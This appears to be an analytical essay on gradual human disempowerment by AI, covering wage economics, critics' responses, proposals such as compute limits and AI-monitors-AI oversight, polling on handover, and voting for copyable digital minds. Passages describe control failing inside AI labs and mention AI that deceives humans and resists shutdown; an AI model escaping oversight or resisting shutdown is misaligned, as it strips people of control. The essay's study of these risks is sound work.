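The economy is the easiest case to follow. Farmers, shippers and baristas supply a woman with coffee because she can pay for it, probably with money she earned by working. Wages make up about 60 per cent of American GDP, and consumer spending about 70 per cent. If AI did the work, the money would go to whoever owned or controlled the AI, and businesses would cater to them instead. Output could grow rapidly while most of it went into computing centres that served no human purpose. Some of the damage would come early, because young people won't train for a profession they expect machines to take, and employers who can't find skilled people will buy more machines.

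Kulveit and colleagues largely share Ball's view that rulers listen to people whose taxes and military service they need. They add evidence from "rentier states", which live off oil or similar income and tend to be less responsive to their citizens. Norway is a reassuring exception, since its democracy was well established before it found oil in 1969 and has remained strong. But Norway still taxes its citizens and needs them to work. AI might also draft laws so complicated that people would need AI to understand them and to exercise their rights.

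The argument about culture is less familiar. Ideas and customs have always needed people to pass them on, and a custom that ruined its followers tended to die out with them. If AIs write, recommend and even read most of what circulates, an idea could spread without benefiting anyone. In a small early example from 2023, a moody and sometimes hostile personality called Sydney emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot. News stories and posts about it entered the training data for later models, and users could then use a few lines of text to get other companies' models to behave like Sydney. Sydney did little harm, but it spread partly because machines could reproduce it easily.

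Human culture would not necessarily decline in this scenario. Kulveit and colleagues compare its possible future to Indigenous cultures in North America today, which may be producing more remarkable art than ever but have little influence on the surrounding society.

People usually expect economies, states and cultures to keep one another in check, as when a government regulates companies, but companies can also influence governments and culture. The tobacco industry, for example, used its money for decades to shape both the law and public attitudes to smoking. Remedies for a problem in the economy or culture can also give the state more power. If people lose their wages to machines and the government gives them a monthly payment instead, they can still buy what they need, but they depend on the government for income and have lost leverage over it. Protecting them from manipulative AI content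 might mean giving the state more power over what they read.

A country could decide to keep humans in these roles anyway, but it might then grow poorer and weaker than its rivals. Kulveit and colleagues cite a study of competition between states which concluded that "what is effective becomes mandatory whether or not it is good for people".

### What the critics say

Tom Davidson, in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, guesses that gradual disempowerment is about a tenth as likely as an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. If AIs did what their owners wanted, he sees no convincing way for everyone to lose influence. For example, a shareholder whose AI manager neglected her interests could tell it to stop. The people who owned the most AIs would then have the most power, and the danger would be oligarchy. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho,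 2025) explores a similar danger, a small chance that AI radically concentrates the economy and breaks democratic institutions. Some humans would still be the main actors in that future, but the rest would have little influence.

Obedient AIs would not solve problems that arise between their owners. Two countries in an arms race might each have a perfectly loyal AI adviser and still not trust each other enough to stop. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Mowshowitz uses the term "Phase 2" for the problem that remains after people have solved alignment and prevented catastrophic misuse. He also warns that "gradual" may mean only a few years.

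People can also keep formal ownership after they lose real control. Britain's tax officials still work for His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, but the King has no say in what they collect. Critics can answer that English kings noticed they were losing power and resisted. Charles I fought a civil war to keep his, and his opponents beheaded him in 1649. If people would fight as hard against losing control to AI, the loss would be neither smooth nor certain.

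Jedlička objects more generally that scenarios of gradual decline include feedback that worsens the decline but leave out feedback that might slow or reverse it, such as mass movements against AI. He thinks the approach of superintelligence could cause an upheaval, which he calls a "social singularity", before the technology arrives. That is a good reason to doubt any forecast in which people become irrelevant without resisting. But Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, and argue that governments could use AI to predict and suppress it. An upheaval also might not favour human control, because frightened governments might race faster to build AI.

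Both sides therefore leave the outcome open. Kulveit and colleagues show that people could lose control even if nobody tried to take it from them, but not that people who saw this coming would fail to stop it.

### What a person's work would earn

Much of the argument depends on wages. According to *AI's big messaging pivot*, Sam Altman wrote in 2021 that the price of many kinds of labour would "fall toward zero", but has said more recently that people will find new things to do. Both could be true if people found new things to do but didn't earn enough from them to live on.

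Suppose that a machine costs $1 a day and makes 1,000 units of some product, while a person makes 10. If companies can buy as many machines as they like, competition will drive the price of a unit down to a tenth of a cent, which is what it costs the machine to make one. The person's daily output is then worth one cent. In general,

daily earnings = daily price of a machine × (person's output / machine's output).

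Working twice as hard would earn her two cents. A cent would still buy ten units of what she makes, so she would not be poorer in every sense. But she also needs housing and food, which require land and energy that machines could use too. If the owners of that land and energy can earn far more by supplying machines, she may be unable to afford housing or food.

In Kulveit and colleagues' simple model, wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete. They rise because the tasks that only people can do limit total output, which makes that work more valuable. A government that watched wages for signs of trouble might therefore see them rising until quite late. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, doubts that the collapse would be sudden, arguing that no laboratory milestone will put everyone out of work at once.

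The calculation has several exceptions, and each protects people only under certain conditions.

*Scarce computing power* would raise the price of a machine above its cost. Suppose there were so few machines that each could earn $5,000 a day designing drugs. Nobody would use one to make the product unless a unit sold for at least $5, and at that price the person could earn $50 a day. Comparative advantage would keep her earnings up only while the shortage lasted. As companies built more machines, her earnings would fall back towards a cent.

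*Demand for human work* protects people whose customers care who does the job. OpenAI's *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026) points out that customers may want human contact and that institutions may require a human to be accountable. In Web Directions' *What remains scarce after AGI?*, the economists Alex Imas and Phil Trammell suggest that human services could stay scarce because humans are. For example, a machine cannot provide a concert by a human pianist at any price. This demand could keep a great many people in paid work, provided their customers had money to spend, but other agents could still run the civilisation they worked in.

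*Ownership* gives people an income without work. Shares in a company whose product anyone can copy might earn little, because competition would reduce its profits, but land, energy and patents could pay very well. In a rapidly changing economy, others can still overtake owners, as industrialists overtook English landed aristocrats. Owners also need a state that will enforce their property rights.

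A government can override the market by law. It could tax machines and pay everyone a dividend, or require that judges be human. But it would have to be willing to do this after it no longer needed its citizens' work, and to keep doing it while other countries did not.

So the wage mechanism makes it hard for people to keep an economic role through the market alone. It does not make them poor if they have other income, and it leaves open whether they could keep political control.

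### OpenAI's "The Eternal Complement"

Hemanth Asirvatham and Elliott Mokski, who work at OpenAI, are more hopeful about what will stay scarce. They published *The Eternal Complement* on 1 October 2026 in OpenAI's *Intelligence Age* series, whose contributors give their own views. The essay starts from the economic idea of complements. Two things are complements if having more of one makes the other more valuable, as a better telescope makes a good question about the stars more valuable.

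Asirvatham and Mokski treat brilliant ideas and the capacity to carry them out as complements. They call that capacity "institutional intelligence", and it includes laws, finance, supply chains and a great deal of unglamorous work. Their main example, as given in 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI员工长文*, a Chinese translation of their essay, is the telescope. Galileo needed a tube and two lenses, while the James Webb Space Telescope cost $10 billion and involved more than 300 organisations in 14 countries. They also cite the economist Nick Bloom's finding that keeping computer chips improving at the same rate takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

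AI has so far made it easier to carry ideas out, so knowing which ideas are worth pursuing has become more valuable. Once AI produces good ideas in abundance, laboratories and factories may be unable to keep up. How far behind they fall depends on how much a mind can learn before it needs another experiment. In a "civilization of depth", better reasoning and simulation would let a mind learn a lot from a few experiments, much as Einstein developed relativity from little data. In a "civilization of width", nature would be too complicated for that, and experiments that a superintelligence designed in an afternoon might take a century to run.

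This is a good argument against expecting intelligence alone to transform everything overnight. If much of science has to wait for cells to grow and spacecraft to arrive, people may have decades to adapt their institutions. But it doesn't follow that humans will do the waiting, building or organising that complements machine intelligence, because machines may do this work too. Robots can tighten the bolts on a telescope, and the essay expects AI to do both kinds of work.

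Asirvatham and Mokski give three reasons why humans would still have a place even if AI surpassed them at both having ideas and carrying them out. People would still have a responsibility to seek knowledge. They may keep a comparative advantage in some mixture of the two skills. And different individuals and groups bring a creative variety that machines would struggle to replace.

The responsibility gives people a reason to go on learning, but they could learn without affecting anything. Comparative advantage guarantees only that people are relatively better at something, which is true even of the woman who earns a cent a day. Variety is a better reason, because many copies of one model might all overlook the same thing. However, developers could train machines to differ from one another, and a civilisation that kept people for their variety might need only a few. The essay makes a good case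 that humans could remain useful for some time, but "eternal" is too strong.

### Ways to keep humans central

If the market won't keep humans central by itself, people will have to do it deliberately. The simplest proposal is not to build superintelligence. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who helped found the Future of Life Institute, argued for this in *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future* (2023) and developed the argument in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He is most worried about systems that combine high intelligence with great autonomy and generality. Under his proposal, governments would track advanced chips, limit the computing power that anyone could use to train or run a model, and hold developers strictly liable for harm from the most dangerous systems. These controls are more practical than they sound because only a few companies can make the chips.

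The main weakness of a fixed limit on computing power is that it becomes less effective every year as programmers find more efficient methods. A model below the limit can then do what once required a model far above it. Governments would have to keep lowering the limit until they were policing fairly ordinary computers, and every country with enough chips would have to take part.

Aguirre wants to keep AI as a tool. For example, a program that predicts a protein's shape when a biologist asks can speed up medicine without pursuing goals of its own. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson says in OpenAI's *Making AI Work For Everyone* that machines may inevitably replace people in some tasks, but there is plenty of room to design AI that makes people more productive.

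Agents, which act on their own over many steps, are often more useful than tools. The writer Gwern Branwen argued in 2016 that they would win in the market for this reason. A firm whose AI waits for a person to approve every step will lose business to a firm whose AI doesn't. Users can also turn an AI adviser into an agent by connecting it to software that carries out its advice. *The future of the firm*, by Asirvatham and Mokski, says in its subtitle that AI might enter a company "beneath, beside, and between us". The subtitle doesn't mention "above", but competition would put AI there if it managed better than people did. Even a pure tool can displace people who always do what it recommends, like the members of parliament who stopped making amendments.

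People might instead try to keep up with machines by linking their brains to computers. Mowshowitz notes that Musk has backed this technology so that humans keep an advantage. The brain would probably be the slow part of any such system. The neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimated in 2024 that human behaviour, from typing to playing video games, conveys only about ten bits of information a second. A faster connection to a computer would not make the person think faster, and the human would contribute less as the computer did more.

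Copying whole brains into computers might remove that limit. But in *The Age of Em* (2016), Robin Hanson imagined an economy of copied minds in which competition favours short-lived copies of a few extremely productive people. People who became machines to compete would face the same pressures as other machines.

Boaz Barak proposes having AIs monitor other AIs to keep ordinary humans in control. According to Mowshowitz's summary, people would also keep aligned systems ahead of misaligned ones, and could use that lead to stop any misaligned AI from becoming capable enough to endanger the world. People would have to trust the monitoring AIs, though they wouldn't need to understand everything the machines do. The plan also requires time. Barak thinks people will quickly lose control on the present path and would need to cap the rate of progress, but he doesn't know a good way to set or enforce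 the cap.

AI companies may be the first places where oversight fails, because they are using AI to develop its own successors. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, has warned about the risks of a handoff to AI inside these companies. Mowshowitz reports that Apollo wants the government to quickly get reports on how far the companies have automated AI development. Such reports would make it harder for a handoff to happen before anyone outside noticed, though they would not stop one. Outsiders could otherwise miss it, because a company could leave its human managers in place long after they had stopped making the important decisions.

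### Mowshowitz's verdict

On 4 December 2026, after reviewing several of these proposals, Mowshowitz concluded that the only plan he knew of that avoided handover without being at least as "doomed or cursed" was not to build superintelligent AI. He thought the others were worse or too unstable to last. He described the companies' approach as "The Plan is No Plan", meaning that they hope to work something out later with the help of wiser AIs.

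Barak could answer that oversight is unstable only while AI improves faster than people can learn to supervise it. He would be conceding part of the point, because his proposal would then depend on a slowdown, but a slowdown is a weaker demand than a permanent ban. The plan in *AI 2040* relies on the same distinction.

Others might accept that human control is unstable but argue that it could still last. Democracies are unstable too, in that they collapse if citizens stop defending them, yet some have lasted for centuries. Davidson asks whether people couldn't respond to problems of gradual disempowerment as they emerge. They might, if they noticed in time and still had the power to act, but Kulveit and colleagues doubt that they would.

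Mowshowitz's standard applies to a ban on superintelligence too. The ban would have to survive changes of government, secret projects and steadily cheaper computing, perhaps for centuries. If it could collapse as easily as the alternatives, it makes sense to compare how long each would last and what would happen when it failed. A failed ban might leave people no worse off than if they had never tried one, whereas a failure to oversee an existing superintelligence could be irreversible. This difference supports Mowshowitz's conclusion, even if he is too confident in it.

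He says it would be really good for someone to come up with a better plan. Nobody has yet, but people have been looking seriously for only a few years.

### If displacement cannot be avoided

If all these proposals failed and nothing anyone did could keep humans in the main role, nobody would be to blame for failing to prevent displacement. But, as with Sutton's case for succession, inevitability would be a reason to prepare for displacement, not to think it good or hurry it along.

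Even if humans could not stay in charge, they might be able to influence how quickly they were displaced, who benefited, and whether the machines that replaced them were conscious and kind. Someone who preferred human self-government could support a carefully designed handover as the least bad option, but she should change her mind if a way to keep control appeared.

Displacement might also be unavoidable in the economy but avoidable in politics. The wage example gives a strong reason to expect machines to do most production if they become cheap enough. It gives a much weaker reason to expect them to make the laws, because voters can prefer a human government even if it costs more. Kulveit and colleagues would object that people who have lost their economic power will find it hard to keep their political power. That is a reason to secure political rights while people still earn wages, rather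 than to accept losing both.

Nobody knows that displacement is unavoidable, so the practical question is how likely it has to be before people should stop resisting it. Let *q* be the chance that trying to keep humans in charge would succeed, *G* what people would gain if it did, and *C* the cost of trying. The attempt is worthwhile when

*q* × *G* > *C*.

If the gain from succeeding (*G*) is fifty times what is lost by trying (*C*), trying is worthwhile when the chance of success is more than 2 per cent. Someone who thinks that displacement is 90 per cent likely should then still try to prevent it. The case is less clear when trying is dangerous. If the most careful companies stopped building AI and the reckless ones carried on, *C* could be very large. For someone who thinks a machine-run future would be better, *G* is negative, so trying isn't worthwhile however likely it is to succeed.

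## Whose preferences should decide

Whether it is worth trying to keep humans in charge depends on who is judging success. Most people would count success as a gain, but someone who hopes that machines will inherit the future would count it as a loss. People who disagree about which future is best can't all have the one they want, but they might still agree about who is entitled to choose it.

Three principles help answer whose preferences should decide. Consent forbids imposing a serious and lasting change on people without their agreement. The all-affected principle gives a say to everyone whose interests are at stake. Impartial welfare requires that the choice serve everyone's well-being equally, whether or not they help make it. When a village decides whether to build a hall, all three principles apply to the villagers, but with superintelligence they apply to different groups, some of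 which do not exist yet.

### Developers and national electorates

AI developers currently make many of the choices about this future. The best argument for leaving them in charge is that they understand the technology and can act quickly. But expertise doesn't remove the need for consent, just as a dam engineer still needs permission from the people who live downstream. In 2016 Sam Altman told the *New Yorker* that OpenAI was planning to let much of the world elect representatives to a governance board, but no such election has taken place. He said that if he were an outsider, he would wonder why these people got to decide what happened to him.

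In September 2026, 74 per cent of Americans said they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Americans also disagree about who should oversee AI. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports that when Fox News asked 1,001 registered voters this question in December 2025, 28 per cent chose the tech industry, 26 per cent state governments and 24 per cent Congress.

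A national electorate has a better claim to decide than a company, since voters can at least authorise a government and remove it. Mowshowitz complains that AI companies talk vaguely about "doing something democratic". Anyone making a precise plan would still have to decide which people should vote. Americans are about 4 per cent of the world's population. If the United States and China agreed on a course together, as they do in *AI 2040*, their governments would represent about a fifth of the world's people, most of whom could not vote their government out. The political philosopher Robert Goodin argued in 2007 that the all-affected principle, taken seriously, would give almost everyone in the world a vote on almost everything. That is quite reasonable for a decision about who runs the world, though it sounds absurd for most laws.

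Everyone alive also bears the risk. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) argue in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* that all humans alive during the transition should get some share of the benefits, because developers will have exposed them to danger. This gives people a claim to compensation, which is weaker than a claim to decide. A farmer in Malawi might receive a generous income from superintelligence and still object that nobody asked him. But if his consent is necessary, so is everyone else's, and any one of eight billion people could stop the project. A majority vote would avoid this by overriding the minority, but no institution exists to hold one, so surveys are the best available evidence of what people want.

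### What people say they want

In *Building an unpopular world* (28 November 2026), Ruxandra Teslo argues that Americans reject even the futures that AI companies describe as success. Her main figures come from one poll of slightly more than 2,000 people, chosen to represent American adults, by Blue Rose Research, a firm that works mostly for Democrats. In it, 65 per cent opposed a world without work, 20 per cent welcomed it and 15 per cent were unsure. Fifty-nine per cent found living in a world run by superintelligent AI unacceptable, 72 per cent opposed legal rights for AI, and 58 per cent said they would push a button to stop AI from advancing. Williams links to Teslo's article when he calls handover "extremely unpopular" with the public, so his claim rests on the same poll.

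An earlier Blue Rose survey of 12,000 Americans supports the finding about work. In *How Americans Feel About a World Without Paid Work*, Ramamurti reports that even among the most supportive groups, young people and non-voters, fewer than 30 per cent thought it would be good if AI did most work and left people free to pursue their interests.

Three other surveys help check the findings about AI government: Rasmussen Reports' *Toplines* (2025), Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, and an international survey by the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that studies how the public could help govern AI.

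| Survey | Who answered | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue Rose Research, reported by Teslo | Just over 2,000 US adults | Whether humans should make all major decisions | 68% said yes |
| Rasmussen Reports | 1,496 likely US voters under 40, autumn 2025 | Whether to take power from most human lawmakers and let an advanced AI "control the majority of public policy decisions" | 41% in favour, 49% against |
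| Rutgers | 5,154 US adults, July 2026 | Whether AI should make the final decision on matters such as hiring, loans and parole without human supervision | Fewer than 10% said yes in each case |
| Collective Intelligence Project | 1,103 people in 69 countries | Whether AI should decide the rules everyone lives under, supposing it decides more accurately than humans | 65.8% said never |

The wording partly explains why the Rasmussen result looks out of place. The pollsters first told people that AI had made significant advances and that many Americans were unhappy with their officials, and then asked about a future in which AI "continues to improve". They also polled only people under 40. Even so, a leading question can't entirely account for 41 per cent. In the same survey, 35 per cent would have given AI control of the world's largest militaries to reduce deaths in war. Torres's claim that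 approximately all of the world's 8.3 billion people oppose a takeover by superintelligence is rhetoric rather than a finding.

The Collective Intelligence Project's question is the most revealing of the four because it separates AI's competence from its authority. Nearly two thirds of respondents refused to let AI set the rules even if it would set them more accurately, so doubts about its ability can't be their only objection. Only 3.7 per cent wanted an AI to make community decisions for them, while 49.7 per cent wanted one to help them understand the issues and leave the decision to them. The respondents were internet users recruited through an online platform, and two thirds were under 35, so the percentages don't describe the world's population. In an earlier round-up, *How the World Lives with AI*, the same organisation found that 58 per cent trusted AI chatbots more than their elected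 representatives, so people can evidently trust AI's advice without wanting it to govern them.

Opposition to superintelligence itself is broad but often conditional. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports on a poll of 1,000 registered voters in late September 2026, which described superintelligence as AI that outdoes people at almost everything, from planning strategy to doing science. Of those polled, 58 per cent opposed companies building it, and 61 per cent thought humans would keep little or no control over it. A year earlier, the same firm asked 2,000 adults a question with more options. Thirty per cent thought nobody should ever develop "superhuman AI", and another 34 per cent would allow it only after confirmation that people could control it and make it safe (Bryson Gillette, *Opinions on Advanced AI Development*, 2025; Transformer,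 *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*). Together, these groups make up 64 per cent against going ahead now, but there is no majority for a permanent ban because the 34 per cent might say yes later.

These polls asked about people's fears, not whether machines should replace humanity. Verasight's *People worry AI could dominate humans* (2025) found that 69 per cent of 1,509 American adults were at least somewhat concerned about that prospect. In a 2026 Quinnipiac poll, 73 per cent were concerned about AI threatening human survival. Bryson Gillette's 2025 survey, which came closest to asking about replacement, found that 66 per cent considered possible human extinction a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, while 23 per cent called it a bad reason. Most of the 23 per cent were probably confused by rating a reason *not* to do something, and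 few are likely to have been successionists.

Wording matters a great deal on these subjects. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares five polls. In mid-September 2026, 55 per cent told CBS News that AI companies should stop or slow down. About a week later, 77 per cent gave Quinnipiac a similar answer, but Quinnipiac's options to stop or slow down included the words "until their safety can be evaluated". A 22-point difference could decide a referendum, so whoever wrote the question for a vote on humanity's future would have considerable power over the result.

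### Whether people would change their minds

Supporters of a machine-run future can reply that the public is rejecting something it does not understand. People once objected to in vitro fertilisation, and many changed their minds after the first birth in 1978, when they could see that the children were healthy. The public might also come to like a world without work.

Americans don't know much about AI. Rutgers asked people to judge whether 12 statements about it were accurate, and they got 48 per cent right on average, which is no better than guessing. People who used AI every day got 49 per cent right, although 82 per cent of them said they understood the basics.

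The evidence does not show that knowing more about AI makes people keener on superhuman AI. In Bryson Gillette's 2025 survey, 72 per cent of those who knew most about what AI could do wanted superhuman AI stopped or delayed until it was safe, compared with 49 per cent of those who knew least. The test of knowledge gave people points for knowing that AI could already deceive humans and resist being shut down, which worried people are more likely to have read about, so it was slightly biased towards this result. People who rated their own knowledge highly were more favourable to superhuman AI, as were those who worked in technology, who may know more or may have more to gain.

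A better test is to inform people before asking what they think. In November 2025, 503 people from the United States and India read balanced briefings on AI agents, questioned experts and discussed the subject in small groups. *People Shaping AI*, from Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, reports that they were cautious about using agents in medicine and finance, but became open to it if there were safeguards, such as having to approve an action before the agent completed it. AI companies helped organise the event. Even so, participants warmed to AI that people could overrule, which offers little support for handing over control permanently.

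People who oppose rule by machines might change their minds after living under it for twenty years. That would be some evidence that life under it was good, but children raised in such a world would have adapted to it, and machines with complete control of schools and news could make almost any arrangement popular. Parents who were unsure about in vitro fertilisation could watch other families first, and a country that disliked the results could ban it. A permanent handover to machines would include everyone and could not be reversed, so people would have neither option.

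### People who are not yet born

Even a unanimous vote by well-informed people would leave out everyone born later. William MacAskill calculated in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) that some 80 trillion people are still to come if humanity lasts as long as a typical mammal species and its population stays about the same, which means they would outnumber us by ten thousand to one. Under the all-affected principle they should have a say, and if welfare is counted impartially, their interests carry nearly all the weight.

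Future people cannot vote on what we build, and nobody knows what they would want. A harder problem is that their wishes depend on our choice. The inhabitants of a world of leisure may be grateful for it, and the citizens of a hard-working republic may be proud of that. Each future would produce people who approve of it, so we can't decide which to build by imagining how they would vote. Their interests are a better guide, because almost anybody will want to be alive, healthy and able to change things they dislike.

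Those interests can conflict with ours over when to build superintelligence. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers only people who already exist, and compares building it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. In his simplest model, people have about 40 years left on average, but could expect about 1,400 if superintelligence cured ageing and disease. A 3 per cent chance of 1,400 years is worth 42 years, so measured by expected years of life alone, people now alive would gain from building superintelligence even if it had a 97 per cent chance of killing them all. Bostrom's fuller models allow for safety research and for each extra year being worth less than the last, and they still often favour accepting a high risk. Under many assumptions, he recommends moving quickly to a sufficiently capable system and then pausing briefly before fully deploying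 it.

A small calculation shows how people's interests diverge. Let *s* be the chance that superintelligence goes well if someone builds it now, *s′* the chance if they wait a year for more safety research, and *m* a person's chance of dying during that year. If we ignore the ordinary years of life that a catastrophe would cost, waiting is better for that person when

(1 − *m*) × *s′* > *s*.

Suppose *s* is 80 per cent. A man of 85 has about a 10 per cent chance of dying within a year, so research would have to raise *s* to nearly 89 per cent to make a year's wait worthwhile for him. For a woman of 20, whose chance is about 0.1 per cent, a rise of a tenth of a percentage point is enough. For someone who will be born in 2200, *m* is zero, and any improvement would justify another year's delay. Bostrom argued in 2003 that, for a utilitarian who counts future people equally, cutting the risk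 of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, finds Bostrom's new position abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom replies in *Optimal timing for superintelligence* that he doesn't endorse the view he is examining, and that concern for existing people might be one caucus in a "moral parliament", where several ethical theories share power. That is a fair defence of the paper. But the comparison with surgery also invites an objection on behalf of existing people, because surgeons need the patient's consent. All eight billion people would undergo this operation at once, and most respondents to Teslo's poll would have stopped it.

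### Votes for minds that can copy themselves

If digital minds have moral status, they might also have a claim to decide. Under the all-affected principle they should get votes, and it would be hard to justify excluding a conscious mind because it runs on a computer. But software can copy itself, so a digital mind could multiply its votes.

Imagine that 1,000 digital minds have the vote and each makes one copy of itself every day, as do the copies. After *t* days their number is

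*N* = 1,000 × 2*ᵗ*.

On day 22 there are about 4.2 billion of these minds, and humans are still the majority. On day 23 there are about 8.4 billion, which is more than the roughly 8 billion humans. Starting with a single mind would delay this by only ten days.

This problem affects digital minds as well as humans. Suppose a rival group of 1,000 doubles only every two days because it has scruples about copying. By day 23 it has 2.9 million members, and the faster group has nearly 2,900 times as many votes. Under a rule of one vote per mind, power therefore goes to whoever copies fastest, however bad their policies. In practice the copying would stop when the computers ran out, so votes would end up roughly in proportion to the hardware each group could afford, and the richest groups would rule even though every mind had an equal vote.

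Denying votes to copies would be crude, because two copies that have lived apart for ten years may have different friends and opinions. Another possibility is to divide the vote, so that a mind that made 999 copies would have to share its one vote with them. This would remove the incentive to copy itself for votes. But a human couple's children each get a full vote, and the digital minds could reasonably object to theirs getting a thousandth. Bostrom and his co-authors would instead coordinate decisions about creating new beings in advance, which avoids treating voters unfairly but requires someone to police every computer.

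With *fixed shares*, a group's power would not depend on its size. Humans might hold half the seats in a parliament and digital minds the other half, however many of either there were. The United States Senate already gives Wyoming as many seats as California, which has more than sixty times as many people. After a census in 1932, Lebanon's leaders gave Christians six parliamentary seats for every five held by Muslims, and they kept the ratio long after Muslims had become the majority. Resentment of it contributed to the civil war that began in 1975. Resources can also be divided in fixed shares. The epilogue to *AI 2040* gives everyone a claim to part of space, worth on average about a ten-billionth of what humanity can reach, under rules against slavery and torture. Some readers worried that people would use their part to preserve a single creed for ever, with AIs enforcing it.

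A *veto* protects a minority more strongly, because even a trillion digital minds could not abolish human rights if humans had to agree. From the seventeenth century, Poland's parliament let any single deputy block its laws. Foreign powers bribed deputies to use this right, the state became too weak to reform itself, and its neighbours eventually divided it up. Vetoes for a few large groups would be more workable than for individuals, but they would still protect whatever arrangement already existed, even if humans were mistreating digital minds.

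*Bargaining* can do better than either when the parties want different things. Humans might care most about Earth and digital minds about distant energy, so both could get nearly everything they wanted. But the result depends heavily on what happens if talks fail. In the standard model of bargaining, which John Nash published in 1950, each side gets what it could have had without a deal, plus half of whatever the deal adds. If neither side could get anything alone, they would split the resources equally. If digital minds could seize 90 per cent of the resources in a war that destroyed the rest, they would get 95 per cent in a deal and humans would get 5. Digital minds could therefore no longer gain votes by copying themselves, but military power could still get them a larger share.

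All of these remedies work better if people adopt them before there are many digital minds and while humans still have the power to insist on them. That timing favors humans, and digital minds might later think the terms unfair. Limiting vetoes to basic rights and irreversible changes, and letting later generations renegotiate the fixed shares, would give digital minds less reason to object than a permanent human majority would.

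### What people would want if they knew more

Votes and bargains take people's wishes as they are, including wishes based on mistakes. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) wanted a powerful AI to correct for such mistakes. He imagined a person who wants a diamond and picks box A, when the diamond is in box B. Someone who understood what the person was after would give them box B.

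Yudkowsky proposed treating humanity's wishes in a similar way. LessWrong's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* describes an AI that would predict what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up further together. It would do this for humanity as a whole and look for the wishes on which people converged. It would hold back where they still disagreed or where it could not predict the outcome with confidence.

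The proposal is attractive because it counts everyone alive and doesn't require programmers to write down the correct values, which they would probably get wrong. It might also correct moral errors, such as the acceptance of slavery in 1700.

But extrapolated preferences may no longer be those of the people they are meant to serve. A devout farmer might want his grandchildren to work his land and attend his church, while an AI predicts that he would care about neither if he had read all of philosophy and thought about it for a thousand years. The philosopher Connie Rosati argued in 1995 that someone who had gained so much knowledge and experience might be too different from the original person to speak for him. The result may also depend on how the farmer's thinking is improved. One friend might send him to a seminar and another on a pilgrimage, and he might come back from each with different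 convictions. Someone has to decide which counts as thinking better, and in Yudkowsky's proposal the programmers make at least the first choice.

Peter Railton suggested a partial answer in 1986. We can ask what the improved farmer would want for the farmer as he is now, rather than for himself. A wise adviser can respect a friend's tastes without sharing them, so the improved farmer might well tell the AI to leave the church alone. This makes extrapolation much less alien, but predicting that someone would agree is still not the same as getting his consent. The approach also can't easily accommodate wishes that people form only by taking part in a decision, like those of the residents who argued about their bypass.

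Extrapolated preferences are therefore more defensible as a reason for an AI to hold back than as permission to act. If an AI predicts that people would bitterly regret a policy, it should warn them. If it predicts that they would be grateful for a policy they now reject, it can try to persuade them. If it went ahead without their agreement, nobody could tell whether it was acting out of respect for their deeper wishes or contempt for their actual ones.

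### The long reflection

People could also do the thinking themselves. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord proposed that humanity should first reduce the risk of extinction to a low level and then spend as long as it needs, perhaps centuries, working out what kind of future would be best. During this *long reflection*, people would go on living ordinary lives and making ordinary changes but put off irreversible steps such as settling the galaxy or redesigning human nature.

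This avoids the worst problem with extrapolation, since the people who change their minds are the ones who have to live with the result. The farmer's descendants could give up the church or keep it. But Robin Hanson objected in 2021 that only something like a world government could stop everyone from acting in the meantime. A government that strong might suppress the disagreement that reflection needs, and might never give up its power. MacAskill calls a version of this difficulty the "lock-in paradox", because a society may have to make some rules permanent to keep its other choices open.

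People now alive would also lose more from the long reflection than later generations would. If it had to come before superintelligence, the man of 85 would not benefit. He would have much less to complain about if people first used limited AI to cure diseases and postponed only the decisions that did not concern his health.

Forethought's "Better Futures" series (2025), written mostly by MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, argues that such decisions matter. It multiplies the chance that civilisation survives by how good the future would be if it did. Suppose the chance of survival is 80 per cent and the future would be only 10 per cent as good as it could be. The expected value is then 8 per cent of the best possible. Making survival certain would raise this to 10 per cent, while making the future as good as possible would raise it to 80 per cent, a gain 36 times as large. The numbers are only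 illustrative, and someone who thinks that most surviving futures would be nearly ideal will conclude that securing survival would gain more.

According to the series, people would probably not all reach the right moral view if left to reflect, and bargaining between groups with different values is more promising, as long as the groups cannot threaten one another. The series also argues that early decisions might last, because an AI could enforce a constitution for millions of years without dying or changing its mind, and designers could create a population with no wish to amend it. MacAskill therefore wants to prevent any group from gaining too much power and to make commitments explicitly temporary. For example, an agreement dividing up the solar system could expire after a fixed period, so that people who knew more would have to renegotiate it.

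That is less ambitious than the long reflection and easier to begin, because nobody has to agree on when the thinking is finished. It still requires powerful groups to give up advantages when an agreement expires, and they will be tempted to keep renewing it forever.

### Choices that nobody can undo

Democracies already demand wider agreement for changes that are harder to reverse. A simple majority can usually change a tax, but amending the American constitution normally takes two thirds of both houses of Congress and three quarters of the states. James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock explained in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962) that when a rule requires more people to agree, decisions take more time and effort, but fewer people have a harmful decision forced on them. It therefore makes sense to require a larger majority when a bad decision could do more harm.

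Permanence increases that harm because the decision can't be corrected. The United States banned alcohol by constitutional amendment in 1919 and repealed the ban in 1933, after people had seen its effects. Permanence also removes the main reason people accept losing a vote, which is that they may win the next one.

Reversibility also matters for those who cannot vote today. We don't know what people in 2200 will want, or whether digital minds will turn out to be conscious. Letting later generations overturn our decisions is the closest we can come to giving them a say.

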